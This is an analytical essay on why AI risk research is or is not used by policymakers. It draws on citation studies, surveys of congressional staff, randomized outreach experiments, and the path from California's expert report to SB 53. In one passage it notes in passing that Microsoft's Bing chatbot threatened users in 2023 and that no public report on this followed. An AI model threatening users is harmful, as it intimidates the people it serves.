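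Before the UN settled on its design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a stricter one. The main committee would contain only experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Industry and civil society would each have a separate advisory council, and each working group could optionally include up to three specialists with industry ties. This would keep some of industry's knowledge while limiting its control. But many leading AI researchers have worked for, taken money from or advised a technology company, so the committee would need to decide what counts as a direct tie.

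Recording dissent would help prevent reports from smoothing over disagreement. A panel could state how many members disagreed with a finding, summarize their reasons in a paragraph and say how confident the majority was. Governments could also record objections this way without being able to block a finding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, which would let readers see both the experts' finding and the objection to it. A length limit would be sensible, because a government might object to every unwelcome sentence and too many footnotes would make the report hard to use.

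A smaller project mostly needs a clear agreement about who decides what. For a study of S4075, Senate staff could help choose the question and the outcomes to measure, such as changes in selection rates and the cost to a small employer. The researchers would publish their plan before collecting data and commit to publishing the results whatever they were. Staff and employers could then have two weeks to point out factual errors in the draft, but could not change its conclusions.

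This arrangement protects a study's findings better than its choice of questions. An employer who can't alter a result can still steer the research away from awkward subjects. Researchers should keep the right to add a question that none of their partners wanted, and should consult people who would benefit from different answers.

Research teams should also publish their log of partners' suggestions and the team's replies. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with its authors' responses. For a small team, a spreadsheet would do, with names removed where people need protection. Critics could check the log for undue influence, and the team could use it to show that a consultation had changed something.

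## Why is AI risk research ignored by its intended users?

A team that studies hiring audits with New Jersey Senate staff can choose a useful question, protect its independence and still never hear its work mentioned in the Senate. The staff may have ignored it, or an aide may have used it to redraft a clause of S4075, which nobody can see because bills don't normally cite research. Anyone explaining why research goes unused has to tell these cases apart, and the usual measure of research use does that badly.

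### Counting citations in policy documents

Policymakers' use of a piece of research is usually measured by counting the policy documents that cite it. Many recent counts come from Overton, an index of policy documents launched in 2019. Its software finds possible references in a document's text, then looks for a matching title, source and year in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference, and the share varied by country, language and subject, so a low count may partly reflect gaps in the index.

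Overton defines policy documents broadly, as documents written mainly for or by policymakers and published by a government, an international organisation, a think tank or another non-profit. Governments supplied 86% of the documents that Murat and colleagues examined, but almost half of the 2,534 sources were think tanks. A paper on biased screening gains a policy citation when a think tank cites it, even if no official reads the think tank's report.

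Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched an earlier version of the index with 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019.

| Papers | Share with a policy citation by June 2020 |
|---|---|
| All papers | 3.9% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% |
| Review articles | 8.1% |
| Conference papers | 0.4% |
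| Papers from 2010 | 6.5% |
| Papers from 2019 | 0.8% |

No published count of citations in policy documents seems to cover AI risk research alone. The closest figure is for mathematics and computer science, but AI risk research also includes legal and social studies, which policy documents cite far more often. The data also end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

This kind of count also works poorly for AI because researchers in the field publish much of their work at conferences or as preprints (papers released before peer review). Fang and colleagues used an index of journals and conference proceedings that leaves out most preprints. In the public comments on AI that Tran and colleagues studied, 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints.

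Even a complete count of policy citations would not measure use. American agencies often cite comments they then reject, and a report's author can add a reference after settling the conclusions. A senator who changes position after talking to a researcher leaves no citation. Besides, most of the 96% of papers without a policy citation were never meant for policymakers, so the figure can't show how often research fails to reach its intended users. A better study would start with papers whose authors had named a user in advance, then interview those users about the decision and compare its drafts.

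### What congressional staff do with science

In *Science communication in Congress*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff who handled energy, natural resources and science for individual members of the US Congress. They began with 16 in-depth interviews, then held structured interviews with 42 staff. They also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had each spent a year working in Congress as fellows.

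Participants described the five main issues they worked on, whether their office already had a position on each, and what they used science for. The researchers called the use "strategic" when science supported an existing position, which is close to symbolic use, and "substantive" when it helped the office form one. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, staff's use was 73% strategic and 19% substantive, and the fellows' figures were almost the same, at 68% and 18%. Akerlof gave a rounder split of 70% to 30% for staff in a talk described in Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (2024). The exact shares are uncertain, but in both versions staff mostly used science to defend positions their office already held.

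This does not mean that staff ignore science. They considered scientific information relevant to more than 90% of their issues, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, and most used it to develop or amend legislation, whether or not their office had already taken a position. A New Jersey office that has decided to support S4075 could likewise use a study to choose between two definitions of a hiring tool.

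A study of childhood obesity policy, described by the American research funder the William T. Grant Foundation, gives a more hopeful picture. It found 6,684 instances of research use in 786 congressional bills, hearings and debates. Of these uses, 68% were conceptual, 13% were instrumental, and 12% justified an existing preference. The obesity researchers worked mainly from public documents, where it can be hard to tell whether a speaker is explaining a problem or has picked the research to suit a position. Akerlof and colleagues asked staff about their office's position, but they covered energy and the environment, among the most polarised subjects in Congress. Neither study dealt with AI. In both, research directly helped to shape a decision in less than a fifth of cases.

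### Bad timing

Policy documents had cited only 0.8% of papers from 2019 by June 2020, compared with 6.5% of papers from 2010. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that papers cited at least twice by congressional committees or politically aligned think tanks were, on average, about ten years old when cited. A finding about how a particular AI model behaves would be out of date by then, because companies replace their models within months, but a finding about how employers respond to audit laws should last longer.

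Some people avoid part of this delay by citing preprints. Tran and colleagues found 921 different preprints in the comments on AI, 44% of which had later been published in peer-reviewed form. An agency that considered only peer-reviewed work would have received those papers later and might never have received the others. But to use preprints, an agency has to judge their quality itself, which takes expertise that many regulators lack.

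### No live choice, or no power to make it

Research can also reach decision-makers when they have no decision to make. Only about a tenth of the congressional offices that Orpheus visited in 2023 were planning to play a major part in AI legislation. Other offices may have already decided. An office that has publicly promised to vote for audits is unlikely to reverse its position because of one study, even a good one.

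The fellows studied by Akerlof and colleagues had master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering, and faced fewer barriers than other staff to finding and understanding science. If offices failed to use science because nobody there understood it, the fellows should have used it to form positions more often than other staff did, but they used it in the same way. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the structure and culture of Congress. Of the fellows, 58% said that other considerations outweighed the science.

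Other officials have a question and a preference but no power to act on them. In some American cities, staff who reviewed AI purchases had no authority to stop them. National governments can be in a similar position. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned that many governments lack the capacity to assess or shape advanced AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. A report might convince such a government that a foreign company's model is dangerous, but the government could still have no way to make the company change it.

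### Too much to read

Faunalytics reports that lack of time was the most common barrier for congressional staff whose office had not yet taken a position. It affected 94% of them, compared with 67% of staff whose office had taken one. These percentages fit groups of 17 and 24 people, so they are rough, but the gap is large. Staff in undecided offices also had more trouble finding information and knowing whom to contact.

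Akerlof and colleagues suggest a reason. Advocacy groups bring research on polarised issues to offices that already agree with them, but staff have to find research on quieter issues themselves. Independent researchers could therefore help most with subjects that no campaign has taken up and with offices that haven't made up their minds, though those offices are likely to have the least time for them.

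Summaries seem to help. Policy documents cited 8.1% of review articles and 4.4% of ordinary articles, although academics also tend to cite reviews more. Length is only part of the problem, since close to 60% of the congressional staff struggled to explain science to people outside the office. A senator's aide who reads about selection ratios still has to turn them into something the senator can say at a hearing. Researchers could write that explanation themselves, and are more likely than the aide to get it right.

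### Distrust of the source

Among undecided staff, 76% said that bias in their sources was a barrier, compared with 71% of staff whose office already had a position. People therefore seem to worry about bias even when they are looking for support for an existing position.

The intended users have some reason to ignore this research. Tran and colleagues found that 56% of organisations that commented on AI rules cited their own work at least once. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for more than half of the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions, so a regulator can't avoid evidence from interested parties just by discounting companies. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38% of universities'. Outside reviewers had therefore checked less of the businesses' evidence, though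 this comparison rests on only 117 business citations.

Organisations often have good reason to cite their own work, because one that has studied hiring software for years may have the best data on it. But an aide with ten minutes to read a report can't check the data, and will probably judge the report by the name on the cover.

### Disagreements that evidence can't settle

Researchers can improve timing, length and trust, but they have less influence over political disagreement, which affects even what research people cite. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang) compared the papers cited by congressional committees under Democratic and Republican control, and by left- and right-leaning think tanks. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference.

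The two sides differed even when they wrote about the same policy. In one pair of think tank reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning report cited research on how a higher minimum affects the distribution of income, and the right-leaning one mostly cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both reports. Even if all 62 were correct and everyone accepted the findings, readers who care most about low pay could still disagree about the policy with readers who care most about employment. In New Jersey, a supporter of S4075 might similarly collect studies of discrimination while an opponent collects estimates of what audits cost small firms.

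Computer science may be especially divided. Furnas and Wang found that both parties cited the same computer science papers only 20 to 25% as often as chance would predict, compared with about half as often for economics papers. Their data stop around 2020, before most AI legislation, so the pattern may have changed. Parties that cite the same paper don't necessarily agree, since each can use it for a different purpose.

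Legislators also have to answer to people who haven't read the research. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2019) points to pressure from local voters and interest groups, and reports that earlier studies all found policy analysis had little independent effect on Congress's decisions. A member may understand a study and still vote against its implications because a large local employer objects.

### The US refusal to back the International AI Safety Report

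The US government commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the final version. Bengio, its chair, confirmed both when the report came out in February. The 2025 edition had listed the US Department of Commerce among its backers, and the department did not answer a request to explain the change.

Nobody outside the US government knows whether it objected to the content. It may instead have been withdrawing from international agreements in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described working-level American officials taking part in the UN meeting where the scientific panel on AI presented its report. A White House adviser spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty, which would fit either explanation.

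Backing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not have committed the US to much. According to the report, its panel of government nominees gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. Fear of new obligations is therefore a weak explanation for the US not backing it. The government may have cared more about what its support would signal about the risks or about international cooperation.

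Consulting a government didn't secure its signature, partly because commenting on a report and signing it are different decisions, probably made by different people. A technical official can correct a paragraph on cyberattacks, but political leaders decide whether the country's name appears. The writers also had the final say, so a government could comment at length and still dislike the result. Giving governments more control might not have helped. The United States took part in approving the IPCC's climate summaries line by line for decades and still left the Paris agreement.

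The refusal also doesn't show that the US ignored the research. Someone in the government read the drafts closely enough to comment, and may have used them since. If the report's team published the American comments and its replies, outsiders could at least see whether the two sides disagreed about the science.

### How much evidence is enough?

Some policymakers say they don't have enough evidence to act. In his 2024 message vetoing a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued the same year that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

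Bommasani and others who favour evidence-based AI policy want policy to generate evidence as well as use it, rather than have governments wait for evidence to appear. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and require them to disclose more about their safety practices. They would also monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Policymakers could agree in advance which findings would lead to which rules, so that people who expect different findings could still work together.

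*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes the opposing case. It argues that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others give no warning, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful missions. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research, and the three researchers worry that AI companies will do the same. They note that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had business affiliations that it didn't list. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute its argument.

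"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 goals for process rules and finds that in February 2025 the US, the UK and Canada had each fully met only one, the creation of a national AI institute.

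The two camps therefore agree on much, including testing, disclosure and incident reports. They disagree mainly about who should have to prove their case when the evidence for a stricter rule is incomplete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy should draw on prediction, technical analysis and historical experience as well as on harms already observed.

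The first International AI Safety Report called the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or unnecessary measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. The UN panel made the same point in July 2026 and, according to Brookings' summary, added that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

In the earlier example of a regulator considering hiring audits, the audits cost $30 million and would avert $100 million of harm if the systems were harmful, so they were worth requiring whenever the probability of harm was above 0.3. Suppose the probability is now 0.8, but the law requires 0.95 before the regulator can act. The regulator can't require the audits and loses an expected gain of 0.8 × 100 − 30 = $50 million. The high standard would make sense if audits cost $95 million, or if a mistaken rule would be very hard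 to repeal. How much proof to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which people on both sides often leave out.

S4075 is largely a process rule, though its ban on unaudited tools is substantive. A senator who won't support it without proof that audits reduce discrimination is asking for data that its public registry would help supply. The three critics' argument is weaker on cost. They call the burden of registering an advanced model practically negligible. That may be true for a company that spends billions on AI, but an outside audit could be a serious expense for an employer with 20 staff. Process rules also don't always produce evidence. New York's audit law, for example, defined its terms so loosely that researchers couldn't tell who was breaking it.

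### Policymakers who ask AI first

Many policymakers now use AI to learn about a subject. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consulting firm Penta Group, reported by Axios, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten said they used it at least once a day. Daily use was higher among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided AI in their work altogether, compared with 5% of Republicans.

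People may not know what has informed their views, and the survey doesn't show that AI changed any decision. But if the figures are roughly right, an aide's first contact with a study may be a paragraph written by a chatbot. This could ease the shortage of time, since the aide can get an answer to a precise question in seconds. It could also spread mistakes. A chatbot asked whether hiring audits work might report that only 18 of 391 New York employers had posted one and leave out that many of the others may not have needed to.

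This kind of use would be even harder to trace, because the aide may never learn which study the answer came from. It could also raise or lower trust in the finding. A Republican aide who would dismiss a university's report might accept the same finding from a chatbot, while a colleague might reject it because no named expert vouches for it.

Researchers can test some of this with little effort. The team studying S4075 could put an aide's likely questions to several AI systems, with and without web search, and check whether the study appears and the answers are right. If the systems keep omitting an important caveat, the team could put it in the same sentence as the main finding, at the top of a free web page.

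## Does engagement make decision-makers more likely to use research?

It is hard to tell whether meeting researchers changes what a senator does, because the offices that agree to meet are probably those already interested in research. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which offices researchers contact and comparing them with a control group. Researchers have run only a few such experiments, nearly all on subjects other than AI. The outcomes they measured range from whether someone clicked a link to whether a policy was in use two years later.

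### Emails about AI

The main experiment on AI is in Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of three kinds of email at random, all with an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December.

| Email | What it offered | Engagement compared with control |
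|---|---|---|
| Story | For example, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition | 34% higher |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet | 28% higher |
| Control | Background on the think tank, with a link to its website | – |

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories drew at least as much engagement as expert information, although Schiff and Schiff had expected a technical subject to favour expert information. Each kind of email also came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics, and legislators engaged equally with both.

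These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which are in neither the paper's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's article for general readers. If 5% of control offices engaged, expert information would have raised that to 6.4%, or 14 more offices per thousand. If 20% engaged, it would have added 56 per thousand. The actual rate may be closer to 5%, since only about 2% of legislators answered the AI survey that Jacobson and colleagues emailed that December, although a survey takes more effort than a click.

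The control emails also offered less to click on. A fact sheet or a story about an arrest is probably more tempting than a link to an organisation's website, so some of the increase may have little to do with how legislators treat research. And clicks don't show whether legislators used the research in their decisions.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than those in legislatures with short sessions and few staff. Anyone who relies on email will therefore tend to miss the legislators with the fewest other sources of information. More encouragingly, offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond than those in states that had.

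Experiments on health show that measures of attention can be misleading. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed state legislators about harmful childhood experiences such as maltreatment, expecting local figures and economic evidence to increase engagement. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports that legislators viewed the first email 42.6% more often when it contained both state and economic data than when it contained only state data, and 20.8% more often than when it contained only national data. But the economic and local data made no difference to how many legislators clicked on the policy brief or asked to consult the researchers, so the team would have wrongly concluded that the approach worked if it had counted only opened emails.

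Stories don't always help either. In trials described in Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, legislators clicked on a fact sheet about substance use more often when the sender described their own experience or reasons for studying the subject. When the sender told someone else's story, legislators were less likely to open the email, reply or click. The story of Robert Williams was also someone else's, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The subject, the sender or the control email could explain the difference.

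### What legislators post and write

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested whether emails changed what legislators said in public. They randomly assigned 3,034 offices of US state legislators on health committees to receive emails and 1,016 to receive none. From March 2020 to March 2021, academics sent each office in the first group up to 75 emails linking to short fact sheets on the pandemic and on problems it affected, such as violence and substance use. The team chose topics that several legislative staff had asked about, and the academics answered replies themselves.

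The researchers then searched legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows". Over 16 months, legislators who received the emails averaged 1.59 such posts, compared with 1.36 in the control group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 24% increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 48%, so the true effect could be very small. This estimate amounts to 789 extra posts, or about one for every four offices that received the emails.

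About 70% of legislators posted nothing that matched. The researchers didn't check whether the matching posts described research accurately, and a legislator can quote a statistic purely to defend an existing position, as congressional staff often do. The emails also led to some direct contact, with each mailing prompting about two meaningful exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or testimony. At that rate, the 75 mailings would have prompted about 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 offices.

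Legislators who received the emails posted less about producing new knowledge, which should worry researchers who want legislators to collect more evidence on AI. The abstract gives the fall as 31%, but the results give a ratio of 0.31, which is a fall of 69%. Scott and colleagues suggest that the emails may have made existing research seem sufficient, and that legislators in the control group may have wanted more studies to resolve contradictory information. A summary of what researchers know about biased hiring software could have the same effect unless it is equally clear about what they don't know, such as whether audits work.

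Crowley and colleagues tested much closer contact in their trial with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Trained staff asked each office in the treatment group about its goals on child and family policy and the evidence it needed. They then matched the office with researchers, prepared those researchers and arranged meetings. Afterwards, the office could ask for briefs, testimony or comments on draft bills. Control offices received publicly available research materials.

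Congressional staff do request evidence when it is offered. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 separate requests in an earlier pilot, which is a good sign of demand.

In the main trial, staff in the treatment group placed 7% more value on research for understanding issues. But staff who have just had free help may feel obliged to speak well of research, so the bills they wrote are better evidence. In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained research language. The proportion of offices that introduced at least one bill containing research language was 23.3% higher in the treatment group.

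It is unclear whether the 23.3% is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, those 60 offices would split about 33 to 27 if the figure is a relative increase and 35 to 25 if it is a percentage-point gap. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about six or ten offices.

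The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, which suggests that the contact changed how offices wrote bills. But "research language" covers calls for new studies as well as references to findings. A bill that ordered a report on hiring software would count, even if nobody had read a study before drafting it. Crowley and Scott add in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. That comparison wasn't randomised, and offices with experienced staff may be better at both citing research and getting bills passed.

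The trial also randomised researchers, either to the programme or to a control group that received standard training materials on working with policymakers. The control group became less engaged with policy over the following months, while researchers in the programme stayed as engaged as before. The programme therefore seems to have prevented a decline, which matters for any scheme that depends on academics volunteering their time.

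Longer contact may achieve more. Crowley and Scott describe an experiment with over 400 community leaders who were trying to reduce substance abuse among young people. The researchers worked with them and tracked their knowledge over about five years. Leaders in the programme were twice as likely as the control group to identify an intervention backed by evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to carry it out. These leaders could choose from interventions that had already been tested, whereas a senator working on AI often can't.

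### Briefings, and who gives them

A legislator who cosponsors a bill publicly supports it, which is a stronger commitment than a social media post. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used cosponsorship to test whether briefings change legislators' positions. Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a southern state legislature. According to Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each of them on four of the bills, chosen at random.

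Even in a small legislature, this design produces about 1,200 pairings of a legislator with a bill, about 300 of them with a briefing. Each legislator's response to the 12 bills without a briefing provides a comparison. Scott and colleagues cite the result as a 60% increase in the likelihood that a legislator would support a bill. For example, if 10% of legislators would have cosponsored a bill without a briefing, a briefing would have raised that to 16%.

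Zelizer argues that legislators hesitate to support a bill they don't understand, and that information reduces their uncertainty. The effect was largest for bills that legislators were ideologically inclined to support. Briefings and signals from close colleagues together increased support by more than the sum of their separate effects. In another of Zelizer's experiments, group discussion appeared to make support for bills less partisan.

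Briefings can explain both what a bill does and what research has found, so these results aren't purely about research use. They still suggest that a briefing on S4075 would most influence senators who are sympathetic to regulating hiring software but unsure about this bill. It probably wouldn't change the mind of a senator who thinks the state should leave employers alone.

The effect of expert information depends on who provides it. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave expert information to legislators in two states. The researchers found no evidence that it changed legislators' positions. The same kind of expertise did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's staff.

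AI researchers can't assume that legislators will see them as more like staff than lobbyists. A campaign group that wants strict rules, or an auditing company that would gain customers from such rules, is clearly closer to a lobbyist. A university team may fall in between. Such a team, if it wants senators to consider a study of hiring audits, could reasonably brief the legislature's non-partisan staff first and let them decide what to pass on.

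### Brazilian mayors

A cosponsored bill may never become law. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) followed research through to a policy in operation. They worked with a national association of municipalities in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power to adopt policies themselves.

Two experiments in Brazil covered 2,150 municipalities in all. One involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores, and could then buy the result of a real trial. They paid with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, giving up about $36 worth on average. They paid more for larger studies, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's.

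Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs. On average, they didn't favour findings that supported their existing beliefs. These results are encouraging, but the officials were spending lottery tickets rather than public money, and the researchers measured the change within minutes.

The other experiment covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors took home a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending the letters.

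In the control group, 32% of municipalities had adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that by 10 percentage points, or about a third. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by about 4 points. The researchers reached officials in 81% of the municipalities. With that sample, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Adjusting for differences between municipalities could narrow this, but the effect could still be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

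The session may also have worked for reasons other than the research. Some mayors may have learned that reminder letters existed, or started thinking more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying, which counts against the second explanation. They acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Testing this would require a third group of mayors who were told to send the letters but not shown the trials.

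### Cities that tested their own letters

The Brazilian mayors were hearing about other people's research. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined whether officials are much more likely to act on a study they helped to run. It covered 67 departments in 30 US cities that had worked on 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioral Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public policy. Most of the trials tested small changes, such as rewriting a letter or email so that more people would respond.

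In 2021 the researchers asked each department whether it had used any of the tested versions since. Departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The researchers also asked 118 experts to predict the results.

| Type of trial | Departments adopted the change | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The change had no effect or a negative one | 25% (4 of 16) | 11% |
| It had a positive effect that could be chance | 25% (6 of 24) | 23% |
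| It had a statistically significant positive effect | 30% (10 of 33) | 47% |
| It required a new communication | 12% (6 of 52) | 30% |
| It altered an existing communication | 67% (14 of 21) | 41% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether departments adopted a change. They adopted 10 of the 33 changes that clearly worked and a quarter of those that had done no good. The best predictor of adoption was whether the department already sent the letter or email. If it did, staff could keep the new wording the next time they sent it. If the letter was new, somebody had to remember it, fit it into the year's work and perhaps find money for it.

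Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the original version of the paper, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They think organisational inertia is a better explanation. Staff turnover may contribute. Departments adopted the change in 33% of cases where they still employed the main person who had worked on the trial, compared with 19% where that person had left. With so few trials, that gap could be due to chance.

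Departments weren't randomly assigned to alter an old letter or create a new one, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways. For instance, departments may have cared more about the letters they already sent. But the gap between 67% and 12% is large, and it held up under several checks.

These results suggest that co-production may not be enough to solve the problem of unused research. The departments had agreed to the trials and helped to carry them out. The trials involved their own residents, so they didn't have to wonder whether the findings applied to them. The changes were cheap, and few people would have objected to them. Yet DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that the cities got only a third of the benefit they would have got from adopting every effective change.

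Decision-makers who help design a study may make its question more relevant and trust its answer more, but their involvement doesn't make anyone responsible for acting on that answer. Researchers and decision-makers should settle who is responsible before the study begins. If a city personnel department wants to test a better way to check screening software, the researchers could build the new check into the form that vendors already fill in. They could also agree with the department on who will update the form if the new version works, and who will take over if that person leaves.

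### California's expert report and SB 53

Nobody has run an experiment on whether engagement changes AI law, but California provides a well-documented case. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covering the most advanced "frontier" models, and called for a more empirical approach. He then asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to report on how the state should handle the technology.

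The working group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and released the final version on 17 June. In July, Wiener amended SB 53, another bill he already had in the legislature, to add requirements for frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

This is close to what Weiss thought instrumental use required. An official with the power to decide had said what was missing, and experts supplied it while the question was still open. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law's opening findings also mention the working group, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

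*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any bill, but several of its eight principles correspond to provisions of SB 53.

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish information about safety and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Each developer sets its own safety standards |
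| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees who assess or manage serious risks | Contractors |
| Independent checks, and legal protection for outside evaluators | Developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators | Compulsory audits, and the legal protection |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Developers report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Most incidents that haven't yet caused harm |
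| Thresholds that the state can adapt | A state department recommends updates every year | Power to change them without new legislation |

The match is good on transparency but poor on verification. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to meet opponents' objections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the committee's list of amendments supports its point about audits.

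The report's three leaders were more positive. They said in a statement that the law moved towards the "trust but verify" principles they had proposed (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It seems to go only part of the way, since it does much more for trust than for verification.

A match between a report and a law doesn't prove that one caused the other. Senator Scott Wiener had tried to regulate frontier models before the working group existed. Some developers were already publishing safety policies, and his office described SB 53 as writing these voluntary commitments into law. The report noted that bills in Illinois and New York would also make developers publish safety protocols. California could therefore have adopted the publishing requirement without the report. SB 53 also sets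 up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which isn't among the report's eight principles.

The report may have mattered most because it signaled what Governor Newsom would sign. Newsom had commissioned it and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed it closely. So Wiener had a strong reason to cite the report whether or not it had changed his mind, and part of its use may have been symbolic. MultiState suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency may have given Wiener the "green light" to put its findings into the bill.

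Most likely, the report helped turn a second attempt at regulation into a transparency law and made that law easier to pass, while bargaining with industry decided how strong it would be. Interviews with Wiener's and Newsom's staff could test this, as could comparing SB 53 as it stood before the report's March draft with each later version. The best evidence of influence would be a provision that first appeared after the report and had no equivalent in other states or in companies' own policies.

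### What carries over to AI

The strongest result on policy adoption, from Brazil, involved reminder letters, which several trials had already tested. A mayor could introduce them cheaply without anyone's permission, and few people have strong feelings about them. Hiring audits are unproven and costly, and a senator can't put them in place alone. Given these differences, we shouldn't expect a 45-minute session on AI risk to raise the adoption of audit laws by 10 points.

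Parts of AI governance resemble the Brazilian case. City officials who buy AI often already have a form or checklist, and some can turn down a product on their own authority. Researchers could test whether adding a question to that form helps officials spot tools with high error rates. This would produce the kind of small, tested change that officials can adopt, and the American city trials suggest they would be more likely to keep it because it alters something they already use. Such a test would not help settle whether the state should regulate AI developers.

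Political disagreement probably reduces the effect of engagement as well. Schiff and Schiff ran their experiment a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had a settled view on AI. Jacobson and colleagues have since described how early AI policymaking became more partisan. If briefings mainly sway people who are already sympathetic, as Zelizer found, they will change fewer minds as more legislators take sides. Briefings could still affect the details of a bill, such as its definitions.

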